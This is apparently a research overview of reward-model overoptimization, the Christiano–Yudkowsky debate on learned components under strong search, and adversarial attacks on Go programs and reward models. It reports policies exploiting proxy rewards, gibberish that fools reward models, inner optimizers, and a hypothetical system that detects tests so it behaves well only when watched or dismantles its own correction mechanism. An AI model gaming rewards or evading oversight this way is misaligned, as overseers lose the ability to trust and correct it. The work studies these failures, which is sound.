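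Larger models and more data generally make a reward model more accurate on new comparisons. But Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, found that a more accurate reward model can hold up worse under optimization. They trained policies to write stories, using as proxies AI judges that read two stories and pick the better one. Some judges answered immediately and others reasoned in writing first. The reasoning judges agreed more often with the gold model, a 32-billion-parameter judge, at every size tested. Yet in seven of eight matched settings, the policy trained with the immediate judge reached a higher peak gold score.

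One policy trained with a reasoning judge rose to a gold rating of 803 on the Elo scale, which converts wins and losses into ratings, and then fell to 501. On the usual version of the scale, that gap means the gold judge would prefer stories from the policy at its peak to its final ones about 85% of the time. A policy trained with an off-the-shelf version of the same judge finished higher, at 542. In a separate test, a reasoning judge saved partway through training, when it agreed with the gold model 79.2% of the time, produced a better policy than a later version that agreed 82.3% of the time. The two kinds of judge also differed in how they were trained, so written reasoning may not have caused these problems.

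The effect of policy size is unsettled. Gao and colleagues compared policies with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters and found that both peaked at almost the same KL divergence. The larger policy gained less because it performed better at the start. With reasoning judges, Raychev and colleagues found that an 8-billion-parameter policy peaked after about 130 training steps and a 4-billion one after about 320, while two smaller policies were still near their best when training stopped at around 460. This looks more like the result of Pan and colleagues, where larger networks exploited a flaw sooner. The two language-model studies don't strictly conflict, since Gao and colleagues measured optimization in KL divergence and Raychev and colleagues measured it in training steps.

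### Training without a reward model

Some methods don't use a reward model. The best known, direct preference optimization (DPO), trains the policy directly on the comparisons, making preferred answers more likely relative to rejected ones. One hope is that removing the reward model would also remove the errors a policy could exploit.

Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, tested DPO and two variants, IPO and SLiC, which use different loss functions. They trained models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts, with seven settings for how far a model could move from its reference policy. They used how often GPT-4 preferred the model's summary to a human-written one as the true reward.

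The win rate again rose and then fell as the KL divergence increased. Models with a loose constraint often did best a quarter of the way through their first pass over the training data, then got worse. The smallest model moved furthest from its reference policy and began to decline almost immediately. The largest model showed little or no decline when trained with IPO. Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning fitted these win rates well, but so did a simple quadratic in d, which is essentially their formula for best-of-n. It would therefore be unwise to draw strong conclusions from the exact shape of either curve.

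The policy can go wrong without a separate proxy because most possible answers never appear in the comparisons. Rafailov and colleagues give an example with three answers and two contradictory judgements, one ranking the first answer above the second and the other the reverse. If the reference policy gives all three the same probability, the DPO loss is lowest when the first two answers are equally likely. This is true of a policy that gives each of them 50%, but also of one that gives each of them 0.5% and puts the remaining 99% on the third answer, which nobody has judged. In larger experiments, the trained models moved probability towards answers outside the data. The decline remained after correcting for the length of the summaries, so padding did not fully explain it.

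*RePO* (2025) reports the same humped curve for a later method of this kind on Llama 3 (8 billion parameters) and Gemma 2 (9 billion). Its experiments increased optimization pressure by filtering the training comparisons more aggressively.

### Curves that keep rising

*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) reports that as best-of-n draws more samples and selects among them with an imperfect proxy, the true reward can rise steadily, fall steadily, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise. The paper states a theorem that rules out any more complicated pattern when the true reward is bounded.

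The theorem is too general as stated. Suppose answers are good between the 80th and 95th percentiles of the proxy and in the top 0.01%, and bad everywhere else. A single draw is then good 15% of the time, the best of 10 about 49% of the time, the best of 100 less than 2% of the time, and the best of 100,000 almost always. The theorem holds only if the true reward has at most one turning point as the proxy's ranking increases. Many reward models may meet this condition, but a curve that has turned once could still turn again.

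A curve can also look safe because nobody has pushed far enough. Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, studied problems with definite right answers, where accuracy can serve as the true reward. In their simplest case, the proxy scores of correct answers follow one bell curve and those of incorrect answers another. With few samples, the curve with the higher average tends to supply the winner. With many samples, the wider curve does. If correct answers score higher on average but incorrect ones vary more, accuracy first rises and then falls towards zero. The turn comes at roughly

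n* = exp( (difference in averages)² / (2 × (difference in standard deviations)²) )

If the averages differ by 1 and the standard deviations by 0.3, the incorrect answers catch up at about 260 samples. If the standard deviations differ by 0.2, it takes about 270,000 samples, so an experimenter who stops at a few thousand would report steady improvement. If instead the correct answers vary more, accuracy keeps rising towards 100%. Yano and colleagues found that scores from real reward models behaved as the theory predicts.

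The decline does appear in practice on problems of this kind. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) reports that accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, rose and then fell with ordinary best-of-n, but kept improving with a more cautious way of choosing among the samples. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) found that the gold reward kept rising for all three proxy sizes it tested when training discouraged behaviour that the reward model had not seen. With most of the other methods in that comparison, the gold reward still declined.

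In one of Raychev and colleagues' tests, weakening the penalty for leaving the reference policy by a factor of 50 raised the peak gold rating from 357 to 1,122. But the recorded KL divergence at the higher peak was only about 0.9 nats, so the test may have covered only the rising part of the curve.

Repeating the whole process with fresh comparisons makes the fall smaller. Gao and colleagues used their formula to estimate the benefit. If a policy covers the same total distance d in k equal rounds, with a new reward model for each, the final gold reward should be higher by β·d·log k. A second round would add 0.69βd, a third 0.41βd and a fourth 0.29βd. The estimate assumes that the coefficients stay the same and that the distances covered in each round sum to d.

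Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, ran four rounds of RLHF with a 7-billion-parameter gold model. In the first round, the gold reward fell below its zero point once the KL divergence passed about 200 nats. By the fourth round, it stayed positive even at high divergence if each round restarted from the original policy. Training the reward model on all the comparisons collected so far gave the best results. Gains flattened after about three rounds, and a small amount of overoptimization remained. Continuing from the previous round's policy, as the estimate by Gao and colleagues assumes, worked much worse because a policy that had already overoptimized could not recover.

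### How much a gold model can reveal about people

Gold-model experiments measure only how far a proxy departs from the gold model. They don't measure how far the gold model departs from human judgements, or how far those judgements depart from what people want. Gao and colleagues name this last gap as the main thing missing from their work. They mention a robot hand that learned from human feedback to look as if it were grasping a ball. A gold model trained on the judgements of the people who were fooled would have scored the trick as a success.

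Their paper also includes an example of the gold model, which supplies the "true" reward, misjudging an answer. One prompt is the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" A weak proxy choosing from 10 samples picked "A sponge", which is the right answer and has a gold score of 0.48. With 100 samples it picked a tornado, which scores −0.34. With 30,000 it picked a pothole, which is a worse answer than the sponge but has a higher gold score of 0.55.

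Similarly, Raychev and colleagues found that 94% of one policy's stories opened with the same line when the gold rating peaked. A judge that reads two stories at a time cannot detect repetition across the whole set. The gold judge was trained on Reddit votes and agreed with them on 79% of new pairs. When the researchers had a different model compare the immediate-judge policies with the reasoning-judge ones, it chose the supposedly better stories in only 42 of 80 cases, which is consistent with no difference.

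Gold and proxy models may also share mistakes, especially if they belong to the same family, as in the experiments of Gao and colleagues and of Raychev and colleagues. If both models overrate the same kind of answer, exploiting that error raises the gold score too, and the curve looks better than it should. Aouad and colleagues used different families, which reduces the risk. But any gold model is less reliable on the strange outputs that heavy optimization produces, and it could overrate or underrate them. A peak at 6 nats under a gold model is therefore no reason to expect one at the same point under human judges.

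These experiments show that a proxy can fail even when it learns from perfectly consistent labels. Gao and colleagues trained their proxies on 90,000 noise-free labels, and optimization still drove the gold reward down. People label less consistently, so there is little reason to expect their labels to produce better proxies. Some direct evidence comes from a 2020 experiment by Stiennon and others, cited by Pan and colleagues, in which human judges rated summaries as worse when a policy had optimized a learned reward too far. Nobody has yet measured with human judges how the turning point moves as reward models and datasets grow, and Aouad and colleagues leave both human preferences and policy training to future work.

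## Why do learned components behave strangely under strong search?

A reward model can be right about nearly every answer that people compared and still be badly wrong about the answers that an optimizer finds. In July 2018, in the comments on Zhu's FAQ, Yudkowsky wrote that he expected the same weakness in any learned component, including a value estimator or an imitation of a human judge, once a powerful system relied on it. Christiano disagreed with him about how much this weakness matters and whether further training would fix it.

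### What Yudkowsky expected from training

Engineers can train a component by gradient descent on a loss that is lowest when the component does some task X. Yudkowsky thought Christiano too often assumed that the trained component would simply do X. Yudkowsky expected it to do X most of the time, but with irregularities, which he called "squiggles", close to inputs that look ordinary.

His model for an irregularity was the adversarial example, such as a photograph with tiny changes to its pixels that looks normal to a person but that a network misclassifies. A simplified classifier shows how a network can be reliable on photographs and still have such faults. Its score is a weighted sum of the 150,528 pixel values in a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, and the weights are equal in size but differ in sign. If every pixel value is raised or lowered at random by the same small amount, most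 of the effects cancel, and the score typically moves by about 388 times the effect of a single change (388 is the square root of 150,528). If the direction of each change instead matches the sign of its weight, all the effects add up, and the score moves by 150,528 times the effect of a single change. That is about 388 times as far as with random changes of the same size. Real networks are not weighted sums, but many behave roughly like one when the changes to the input are small.

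Yudkowsky then argued that a capable system produces unusual inputs for its own components just by pursuing a goal. Almost any plan that succeeds at a hard task is strange compared with a random plan, and it may be strange in other ways too. If a learned component scores the plans, the search will favour those the component overrates, even without an outside attacker.

He also denied that more computing power would remove the irregularities, at least in any realistic amount. As evidence he pointed to generative adversarial networks (GANs), in which one network produces images and another tries to tell them from real ones. If training reliably reproduced its target, he argued, researchers would have made GANs stable within six months of their invention. Christiano replied that the inventor, Ian Goodfellow, had by his own account got one working on the night he thought of it, and that the later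 instability was roughly what one would expect in theory. Christiano would have been content for alignment research to progress as GAN research had. He could accept a lot of tinkering, as long as the amount didn't grow with the cost of the AI project and the work could happen alongside the project.

### Typical cases and selected cases

A network that generates pictures of faces has to model typical cases. Its samples resemble its training pictures, and a rare fault spoils only an occasional picture. A network that scores how face-like pictures are is harder to get right if someone then searches for the highest-scoring picture. When people searched early image classifiers this way, they tended to get nightmarish patterns.

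Suppose a scoring network is 99.9999% accurate, but it scores the one candidate in a million that it misjudges above every good candidate. If a system draws 1,000 candidates and keeps the one with the highest score, it has about a 0.1% chance of keeping a bad one. With a million candidates the chance is 63%, and with ten million it is nearly 100%. Engineers would have to make the fault 10,000 times rarer to keep the risk at 0.1% with ten million candidates. These figures are for blind sampling. A search that uses the network's gradients, as searches for adversarial pixels usually do, can find a fault in far fewer attempts.

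A system can also combine the two kinds of network, using one to generate typical candidates and the other's score to choose among them. The KL penalty in RLHF has a similar effect, because it keeps the policy near the reference policy's typical answers. Favoring typical outputs does little harm when the goal is a picture of a face, since good pictures of faces are typical, but it is a greater drawback when the goal is a plan that works better than anything people have tried.

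### Training on the inputs that search finds

Christiano said he didn't really know what Yudkowsky meant by squiggles. Models can perform poorly on data unlike their training data, but engineers can collect the strange inputs a system generates, train on them, and repeat the process as the inputs change. He agreed that nobody should expect good results from training on normal inputs and then applying powerful optimization to find abnormal ones, but he didn't think anyone had to do it that way.

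The idea already had a theory behind it. A robot that learns to drive by copying a person may make a small steering error, end up somewhere the person never went, and do even worse there. *Reinforcement and Imitation Learning via Interactive No-Regret Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2014) studies an interactive remedy in which the learner trains on the situations its own behaviour leads to. The paper extends earlier methods to account for how serious each mistake is. Its analysis relies on online learning, also the source of Christiano's "online regret bound".

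In online learning, a learner faces a sequence of cases and can update after each one. Its regret after T rounds is

regret = (learner's total loss) − (total loss of the best single model in a comparison class)

A regret bound limits how much worse a learner does than the best model in its class, for any sequence of cases, even one chosen by an opponent. The simplest version assumes that the class contains N models, that one of them is always right, and that the learner finds out the correct answer after each round. The learner predicts what most of the remaining models predict, then discards every model that was wrong. Each mistake means that at least half of the remaining models were wrong, so the learner can make at most log₂ N mistakes. With 2¹⁰⁰⁰ models, the limit is 1,000 mistakes, however long the sequence.

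If no model is perfect, the learner can give each model a weight and shrink the weights of models that do badly. For losses between 0 and 1, the standard guarantee is

regret ≤ √(T · ln N / 2)

For the same 2¹⁰⁰⁰ models, this is at most 1.9% per round after a million rounds and 0.19% after a hundred million. The learner's average loss approaches that of the best model in the class, so the guarantee is of little use if the class contains no good model.

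A learner often sees only the result of the action it took. One commenter quoted a bound for that setting, 2√(d · log d · T), where d is the number of options, and worried that d would be exponentially large. Christiano answered that better algorithms separate two quantities that this formula treats as one. The size of the class appears only inside the logarithm, while the factor outside it is the number of options the learner must try before it gets a useful signal. Expert demonstrations can keep that factor small.

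This proves little about neural networks. A network with a billion 16-bit parameters can be any of 2^(16 billion) models, so the simple argument allows 16 billion mistakes. Christiano's claim was empirical. He thought the evidence so far was consistent with networks behaving in practice as if they had a useful regret bound.

He made a more specific guess about adversarial examples. A network probably has to be larger and trained on more data to classify every slightly altered image correctly than to get most of them right. With a large enough network and enough data, adversarial training (finding inputs that fool a network and training on them) would probably work. He asked whether Yudkowsky wanted to predict the opposite.

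He compared alignment to writing a cryptography library. The first versions have bugs, but once the library works, people can raise its security settings as computers get faster, without having to redesign it. He thought there was more than a one-in-three chance that alignment is this kind of problem, and took Yudkowsky to be more than 90% confident that it isn't.

### Mistakes that nobody can undo

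A model with a low average loss can still make a catastrophic mistake. Christiano called this the harder problem, and gave the example of a model that fails by dismantling the mechanism meant to correct it.

Christiano's answer was to demand less precision. He defined a catastrophic failure as one that people can never recover from, even if it happens in a laboratory. A model can avoid such failures without knowing exactly where acceptable behaviour ends, just as a hiker can avoid falling off a cliff without knowing exactly where the edge is. Christiano hoped that keeping a wide margin would not be much harder for a model than doing the task alone. He also hoped that engineers could train models to keep that margin, which requires distinguishing a model that always does so from one that would fail catastrophically in some case.

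Ordinary regret bounds don't provide this. According to the forum post *Online Learning 3: Adversarial Bandit Learning with Catastrophes*, regret often grows in proportion to the gap between the best and worst possible outcomes. If the worst loss is 1,000 instead of 1, the bound above becomes 1,000 times larger, and the learner needs a million times as many rounds to get the same average guarantee.

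*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) proves a no-regret guarantee for an agent whose mistakes may be permanent but who can ask a mentor for help. The proof requires that the agent can apply what it learns to similar situations, and it also needs one of two further conditions. The first is that the mentor's possible policies are not too flexible and the sequence of situations is random enough that nobody can aim it at a tiny set of them. Strong search could violate this condition, because it exploits irregularities by aiming at tiny sets of inputs. The second is that the possible policies have a finite "Littlestone dimension", which is the number of mistakes an opponent could force on the best possible learner. This condition allows hostile sequences, but for a large network the dimension could be enormous.

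Another commenter objected to Christiano's plan, doubting that people could separate catastrophes from the rest of the work if they wanted an AI system to help with something as large as preventing nuclear war. They could split the work into many small decisions and have several copies vote on each, but the copies would probably make the same mistakes. If eleven copies were each wrong 10% of the time, the majority would be wrong only 0.03% of the time if their mistakes were independent, but 10% of the time if they all made the same mistakes.

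The commenter added that the effect of one decision often depends on others. A mistyped character ruins a program that is otherwise correct, but does no further harm to one that already contains a syntax error. A score that adds up average performance and subtracts a penalty for catastrophes does not capture this. Christiano replied that the overseer could judge each decision by its effect given everything else the system does, and could penalize a first mistake for the harm it would later cause. The penalty for catastrophes was instead meant to stop a few decisions from mattering overwhelmingly more than the rest. He also thought the objection mattered only if another kind of AI system would handle these problems better. Having the overseer judge decisions handles combined effects better than shared errors, since the overseer may have the same blind spot as the system.

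Another commenter asked about mistakes after deployment, since a learner with a limit of 1,000 mistakes might make 400 in training and could make the other 600 at any time, perhaps all in a row. Christiano agreed, saying that using up all the mistakes in training would take perfect adversarial training, which he called extremely infeasible. After a catastrophe, there is generally no chance to correct the model.

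Christiano wanted to use the guarantee about average performance to check models. Engineers would train a system to search for inputs on which a given model behaves badly, and run it on that model repeatedly. If this checker fails 10% of the time, 10% of the tests are wasted, but that doesn't mean the model fails on 10% of its inputs. A commenter objected that a checker could do well on most models and still fail on the one engineers are about to use. Christiano answered that about half of the checker's training would be on the current model, so failing there would badly lower its average performance.

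Repeated checks help only to the extent that their errors are independent. If a checker misses a fault 10% of the time and its attempts are independent, it will miss the fault in all ten of ten attempts once in ten billion. If it misses the fault because of a blind spot, repeating the check doesn't help. Christiano acknowledged that the plan depends on checking being "not too hard", and said that "we are just screwed anyway" if nobody can train a system to do it.

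### Go with and without an outside check

Two months earlier, Yudkowsky had raised related objections in *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal* (2018), a Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) post that includes Christiano's replies. Christiano's proposal starts with a fairly weak AI system that people trust. Many copies work together on questions too hard for one copy, and engineers train a new system to imitate the group. They then repeat the process with copies of the new system.

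Christiano had offered AlphaGo Zero, a 2017 program that learned Go entirely by playing against itself, as a model for this. Its network suggests moves and estimates who is winning. A tree search uses the network to explore many continuations and find better moves than the network would alone. Engineers train the network to predict the results of the search, and the improved network makes the next search stronger. Yudkowsky accepted that this works but attributed its success to the rules of Go, which determine who won each game regardless of the network's estimates.

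He contrasted it with a network that plays somewhat better moves the longer it runs. Engineers could train a second network to jump straight to the state that the first one reaches after 100 steps, run it for another 200, and train on the result. If the original network would have stopped improving at some point, the shortcuts only make it reach that point sooner. It settles on one or more conclusions, and no outside check can reveal that they are wrong. Yudkowsky thought that Christiano's proposal had the same limitation, so it could work only if the original system would become very capable given unlimited time.

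Christiano agreed that the process could do no better than a person with unlimited time to think. He didn't consider this a strong objection, because he expected people to reach good enough answers eventually. Yudkowsky thought well of what a civilization of long-lived copies of Christiano might do, but the proposal used people who each worked for a single day. He doubted that any number of such workers, each of below-average intelligence, would understand the group's work well enough to keep it on course.

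### X and only X

External tests can show that a system does what it should without revealing what else it does. Yudkowsky gives the example of a program meant to solve a Rubik's Cube. Engineers can run it, check whether it solves the puzzle, count its moves, and use the results as a loss. But the program might also vary the computer's memory activity to send mobile-phone signals. The engineers want a program optimized only to solve the cube, but their tests measure only how well it does so. Yudkowsky called this the "X-and-only-X" problem. He thought that a team that ignored it could move faster than one that tried to solve it, and that difficulties of this kind might together add two years to a careful project.

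A perfect imitation of a trustworthy person would avoid the problem, because it would have no properties that the person lacks. Yudkowsky considered this the most interesting idea in Christiano's proposal, but asked how quickly the protection disappears as the imitation gets worse. An imitation that differs from Christiano only by being slightly less intelligent would still be fairly safe, but one that is only good enough to fool a human judge could do anything the judge can't detect.

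Christiano also calculated how poorly ordinary sampling detects rare faults. In his example, a group of AI systems exchanges a quadrillion messages, and at a billion of those places a bad message could corrupt the result. A dishonest predictor of human behaviour gives a bad message a one-in-a-million chance at each of those billion places, so about 1,000 get through, yet this lowers the probability it gives each honest message by only one part in a million. Comparing its predictions with a million samples of real human behaviour would shift the odds against it by a factor of only 2.7. Reaching 1,000 to 1 would take about seven million samples, each a day of someone's work. Christiano thought a cleverer test could catch each bad predictor with a small, fixed number of samples, though he had become pessimistic about methods that compare large numbers of predictors.

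Christiano agreed that perfect imitation was unrealistic and said he wasn't counting on it. He hoped that a smarter overseer with access to a system's internal workings could recognize actions with harmful side effects, and that other methods could identify situations where the system was likely to go wrong. He said that if someone convinced him either was impossible, he would be largely convinced that his approach was doomed.

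Weak judges make the problem worse. Suppose a large group of AI systems collectively searches for whatever its individual members approve of most. Their approval is then a proxy reward, and the group may be much more capable than any member giving it. Flattery, misleading arguments and plans with well-hidden flaws can all raise approval. Yudkowsky expected the group to manipulate its members by default. Even honest, well-meaning members would not prevent this if none of them understood what the group was doing. Christiano agreed that trustworthy members can together carry out a harmful search. He hoped to combine them in ways that add capability without such a search, and proposed experiments to find out how far people can break difficult thinking into safe pieces.

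### When an irregularity has a goal

An ordinary irregularity makes a component wrong about certain inputs. Yudkowsky warned that an irregularity could also grow into a "daemon", which researchers now usually call an inner optimizer. This is a part of a trained system that itself searches for ways to achieve a goal, not necessarily the one the designers trained for.

Gradient descent could produce a planner without anybody intending it. Many tasks reward planning, so updates that build a planning procedure into the network will lower the loss. The planner needs a goal, and any goal that leads to good behaviour on the training data will do. On unfamiliar inputs, it may still plan well but pursue the wrong goal. Yudkowsky's precedent was natural selection, which favoured people who left more descendants but produced people who want many other things. Christiano made a similar point about the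 Rubik's Cube. Training for X selects only for X, but it can produce a system that pursues Y through actions that serve both.

An inner optimizer is more dangerous than an ordinary blind spot because its errors can all serve the same goal. One commenter imagined a system that spends 99% of its thinking on doing what people want and 1% on working out whether it is being tested. It would behave well in every test it recognized. Christiano replied that engineers have to be more likely to trigger the bad behaviour in training than the world is to trigger it later. They could improve their chances by setting the network's internal activity directly instead of looking for an input that produces it. They could also search for any sign of suspicious thinking, which should be easier to find than a complete harmful act. The commenter doubted that methods for reading a network's internal activity would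 be good enough to find the hidden 1%.

### Superhuman Go programs that lose to weak play

Go is a good test of the dispute, partly because its rules provide the outside check that Yudkowsky thought so important. KataGo, a leading open-source Go program trained by playing against itself, plays far better than any person. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) describes an adversary, a second program trained only to beat KataGo. The adversary lets KataGo form a ring around a small group of stones, then surrounds the ring. KataGo doesn't detect the danger until it is too late to save its stones. The adversary won 97% of games against a 2022 version of KataGo, and later versions of the adversary could win even when KataGo examined ten million positions before each move.

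The adversary is otherwise weak enough to lose to human amateurs. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned its strategy and beat several superhuman programs without a computer's help. According to the project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, the strategy is simple enough for an amateur to copy. In ordinary play, KataGo is stronger than the best humans. When Shin Jinseo, the world's strongest professional, played it in 2026, he received a two-stone head start and extra time to make the match roughly even, according to Go Magic's *Shin Jinseo vs KataGo* (2026).

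These results support Yudkowsky's claim that a system can perform excellently on average and still have faults that search can find. They also qualify his contrast between the two ways of training a Go program. The rule for winning corrects a network only in games that are played, and KataGo's self-play apparently didn't reach enough positions of this kind for it to learn them. But KataGo's fault is a blind spot, not an inner optimizer with a different goal, because it chooses its moves to win even in the games it loses.

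### Attempts to harden them

Christiano's reply would be to train on the positions the adversary found. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean et al., 2024) tested this and two other defences, each time training new adversaries that could consult the defended program's network. The table shows how many positions the defended program's tree search examined before each move. For KataGo, 64 is enough for superhuman play.

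| Defended program | New adversary's strategy | Positions examined per move | New adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | Gift | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds of attack and defence | Ring, from the ninth round | 65,536 | 42% |
| KataGo after nine rounds of attack and defence | Ring, trained separately | 512 | 81% |
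| New program with a different type of network | Ring | 65,536 | 78% |

KataGo's developer had begun the first defence in December 2022 by starting 0.08% of KataGo's practice games from hand-written ring positions, a share that later grew to a few tenths of a percent. This worked well against the original adversary. The new "gift" adversary used a different weakness, in which KataGo gives away two stones for no benefit and then cannot recapture because of the rule against repeating a position. Training this adversary took 6% as much computing power as training KataGo. The developer then added to KataGo's training positions from the gift adversary and from another ring adversary, but Tseng and colleagues found a larger ring that still worked.

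For the second defence, they alternated between training an adversary and training KataGo to resist it. In each round, KataGo played 18% of its games against the latest adversary and the rest against itself. It quickly learned to win more than 95% of games against each adversary it trained on, but the next one usually found a variation. People barely notice the differences between these variations and find them about equally easy to defend against. The separately trained adversary in the table needed less than 5% of KataGo's computing power. It was much less effective against deeper search, winning only 4% of games when KataGo examined 4,096 positions per move.

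The third defence tested whether the fault came from the type of network. KataGo uses a convolutional network, which combines information from small neighbourhoods of the board and might therefore handle large rings poorly. Tseng and colleagues trained a program with a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly. It reached the level of top human players, but even the original adversary won 2.5% of games against it without further training. This makes self-play, or deep learning in general, the more likely cause.

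These results fit well with what Christiano said about retraining. KataGo learned to beat each known adversary with relatively little computing power, as a learner with a good regret bound would. Within the nine rounds, finding new attacks took 18 times as much computing power as defending against them. But a regret bound doesn't rule out a new mistake on the next new input, and Tseng and colleagues kept finding such inputs. KataGo also failed to learn a danger that amateurs can easily learn to avoid, which is not encouraging for Christiano's hope of a wide margin. However, nobody had trained it specifically to keep well clear of rings, so this isn't a direct test of that hope.

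Go should be an easy case because the programs are far better than people, an opponent can only make legal moves, and playing well doesn't conflict with being hard to exploit. Even for Go, nine rounds are too few to settle Yudkowsky's claim about computing power. Tseng and colleagues think that a much larger and more varied collection of attacks might be enough, and suggest looking for more efficient ways to produce them.

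The same pattern appears in other systems. *Probing and Enhancing the Robustness of GNN-based QEC Decoders with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) tests a network that works out which errors have occurred in a quantum computer. An attacking program trained by reinforcement learning fooled the network 91.2% of the time. Adversarial training cut this to 16.2%, but also lowered accuracy on ordinary data from about 96% to 94.5%. When the attacker trained again, it found a different weak point, which accounted for most of its successes. Successful attacks on the original weak point were down by 96%.

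A partner that isn't trying to sabotage the game can also expose an agent's faults. *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient* (2025) studies agents that play a game together without seeing each other's positions. One agent earned a reward of 240 when it played with a copy of itself, but only 4.6 with a partner that the researchers found by search. The agent had learned to assume that the two would pass each other clockwise, which was always true of its copies. The search method is designed to avoid partners that merely sabotage the game, so the low score reflects a real gap in what the agent had learned.

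### Reward models under search

*Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish* (2026) found even larger failures in reward models. In its experiment, a language model writes text, and a fixed random substitution of tokens (words and word fragments) turns the text into gibberish. The reward model scores only the gibberish. Before training, the average score was −18.15, and only 1.1% of the outputs scored higher than GPT-5's answers to the same prompts, which averaged 17.48. After the researchers used reinforcement learning to train the language model for higher scores, the average rose to 43.78, and every output scored higher than GPT-5's answer. The substitution stayed the same throughout, so the gain came from the language model learning which gibberish the reward model overrates.

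The experiment strongly supports Yudkowsky's claim that search finds inputs on which a learned component is absurdly wrong, and that random testing badly understates the problem. But he expected irregularities near ordinary-looking inputs, and the experiment found them in gibberish, which a simple filter could reject and a KL penalty would normally keep a policy from producing. Searches also vary greatly in how much they find. Kwa and colleagues' automated search for strings that Starling would overrate found only a modest weakness.

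Christiano's remedy has had some success here too. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) reports an experiment that trained reward models on inputs designed to fool them, then used those reward models for RLHF with two Llama models, of 3 and 8 billion parameters. With the stronger of two levels of adversarial training, policies stayed closer to the reference model than with an ordinary reward model, and an AI judge preferred their answers. RLHF itself searches for whatever the reward model overrates, so this is a better test than replaying old attacks. It is still a fairly gentle test, because the researchers used a KL penalty throughout. The AI judge may also share some of the reward model's blind spots.

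## Why can questions of value have several stable answers?

Adversarial training can repair a reward model only if someone knows what score the strange input should have received. We can eventually check a prediction against what happens, but we may have nothing to check a value judgement against except more judgements. Yudkowsky based item 21 of *AGI Ruin* on this difference. The 2022 essay lists reasons to doubt that people will be able to control very capable AI.

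A system with a wrong belief makes wrong predictions, which raise its loss, and gradient descent corrects the belief. Training corrects faulty ways of forming beliefs for the same reason. Questions about what the world is like, and how to find out, therefore have something close to a single answer. But Yudkowsky wrote that the choice of an objective has "unbounded degrees of freedom and multiple reflectively coherent fixpoints". A fixpoint is a position that a process leaves unchanged. An objective is reflectively coherent if a system that has it would, on reflection, see no reason to change it. If such an objective fits every case in training but differs from the intended one elsewhere, no failed prediction will reveal the difference.

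### Two update rules

Two small formulas make the contrast exact. In the first, a factual estimate x moves halfway to the truth T at each step:

x → x + ½(T − x)

In the second, a position v on some question of value changes only in response to itself:

v → 1.5v − 0.5v³

The table follows both rules from starts of 0.1 and −0.1, with the truth set at 1.

| Step | Estimate from 0.1 | Estimate from −0.1 | Value from 0.1 | Value from −0.1 |
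|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.100 | −0.100 | 0.100 | −0.100 |
| 2 | 0.775 | 0.725 | 0.223 | −0.223 |
| 4 | 0.944 | 0.931 | 0.475 | −0.475 |
| 6 | 0.986 | 0.983 | 0.845 | −0.845 |
| 8 | 0.996 | 0.996 | 0.998 | −0.998 |

The estimate's error halves at every step, so the starting value soon has little effect. Even a starting value of a million would add only about 20 steps.

The fixed points of the second rule are the solutions of v = 1.5v − 0.5v³, which are −1, 0 and 1. The slope of the rule at a fixed point, given by 1.5 − 1.5v², is the factor by which each step multiplies a small deviation. At 0 the slope is 1.5, so small deviations grow. At 1 and −1 the slope is 0, so they die out. Any start between 0 and about 1.73 leads to 1, and any start between about −1.73 and 0 leads to −1. If something pushes v from 1 to 0.8, the next two steps bring it back to 0.944 and then 0.995. If −1 were a wrong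 answer, the rule would undo a small correction to it just as easily.

The second rule doesn't favour 1 over −1, so an engineer who wants 1 has to choose a suitable starting point or intervene later. In his 2018 comments on Zhu's FAQ, Yudkowsky said that choosing an objective takes "non-environmental data".

The formulas illustrate his claim but are not evidence for it, because nobody has shown that a trained system's values follow anything like the second rule. The first rule is an example of a more general result. If a rule brings every pair of starting points closer together by at least some fixed proportion, it has exactly one fixed point. It is still unknown whether training and reflection shrink differences in values in this way.

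### What stronger search reveals

Suppose an assistant reminds patients to take their medicine. Each of the first ten reminders in a week does one unit of good. Each further reminder does one unit of harm, because patients get annoyed and start ignoring the reminders. Objective A counts both the good and the harm, while objective B counts every reminder as one unit of good. In training, the assistant never sends more than ten reminders a week, so the two objectives agree on every training case.

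| Most reminders it can send | Choice under A | Choice under B | Value of B's choice according to A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| 12 | 10 | 12 | 8 |
| 30 | 10 | 30 | −10 |

Watching a weak assistant wouldn't tell the engineers which objective it has. Unlike the irregularities in the previous section, objective B is simple and consistent, so more careful testing of ordinary cases wouldn't find an odd gap in it. An assistant pursuing objective B could predict the patients' annoyance perfectly and send 30 reminders anyway.

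### Does human feedback push back too?

One objection is that factual data are also limited. Many theories fit any finite set of observations, yet systems still learn to predict new observations. Developers also train models on human preferences, so a bad objective can raise the loss just as a bad prediction can. In the example, the engineers could send patients twelve reminders in a trial and ask what they thought, and the answers would count against objective B.

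People who defend Yudkowsky's argument reply that factual skills depend on each other in a way that values don't. A flaw in reasoning that spoils predictions about chemistry will probably spoil predictions about other subjects too, so there are many chances to correct it. But a system can care less about people without being worse at physics or economics. They add that a system could have an unrelated goal, such as computing digits of pi, and still do what its trainers want because it expects this to serve the goal, in which case training would have no bad behaviour to correct.

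People are also a less reliable standard than the physical world. *AGI Ruin* notes that human raters make regular, predictable mistakes, so a perfect model of their ratings would reproduce those mistakes.

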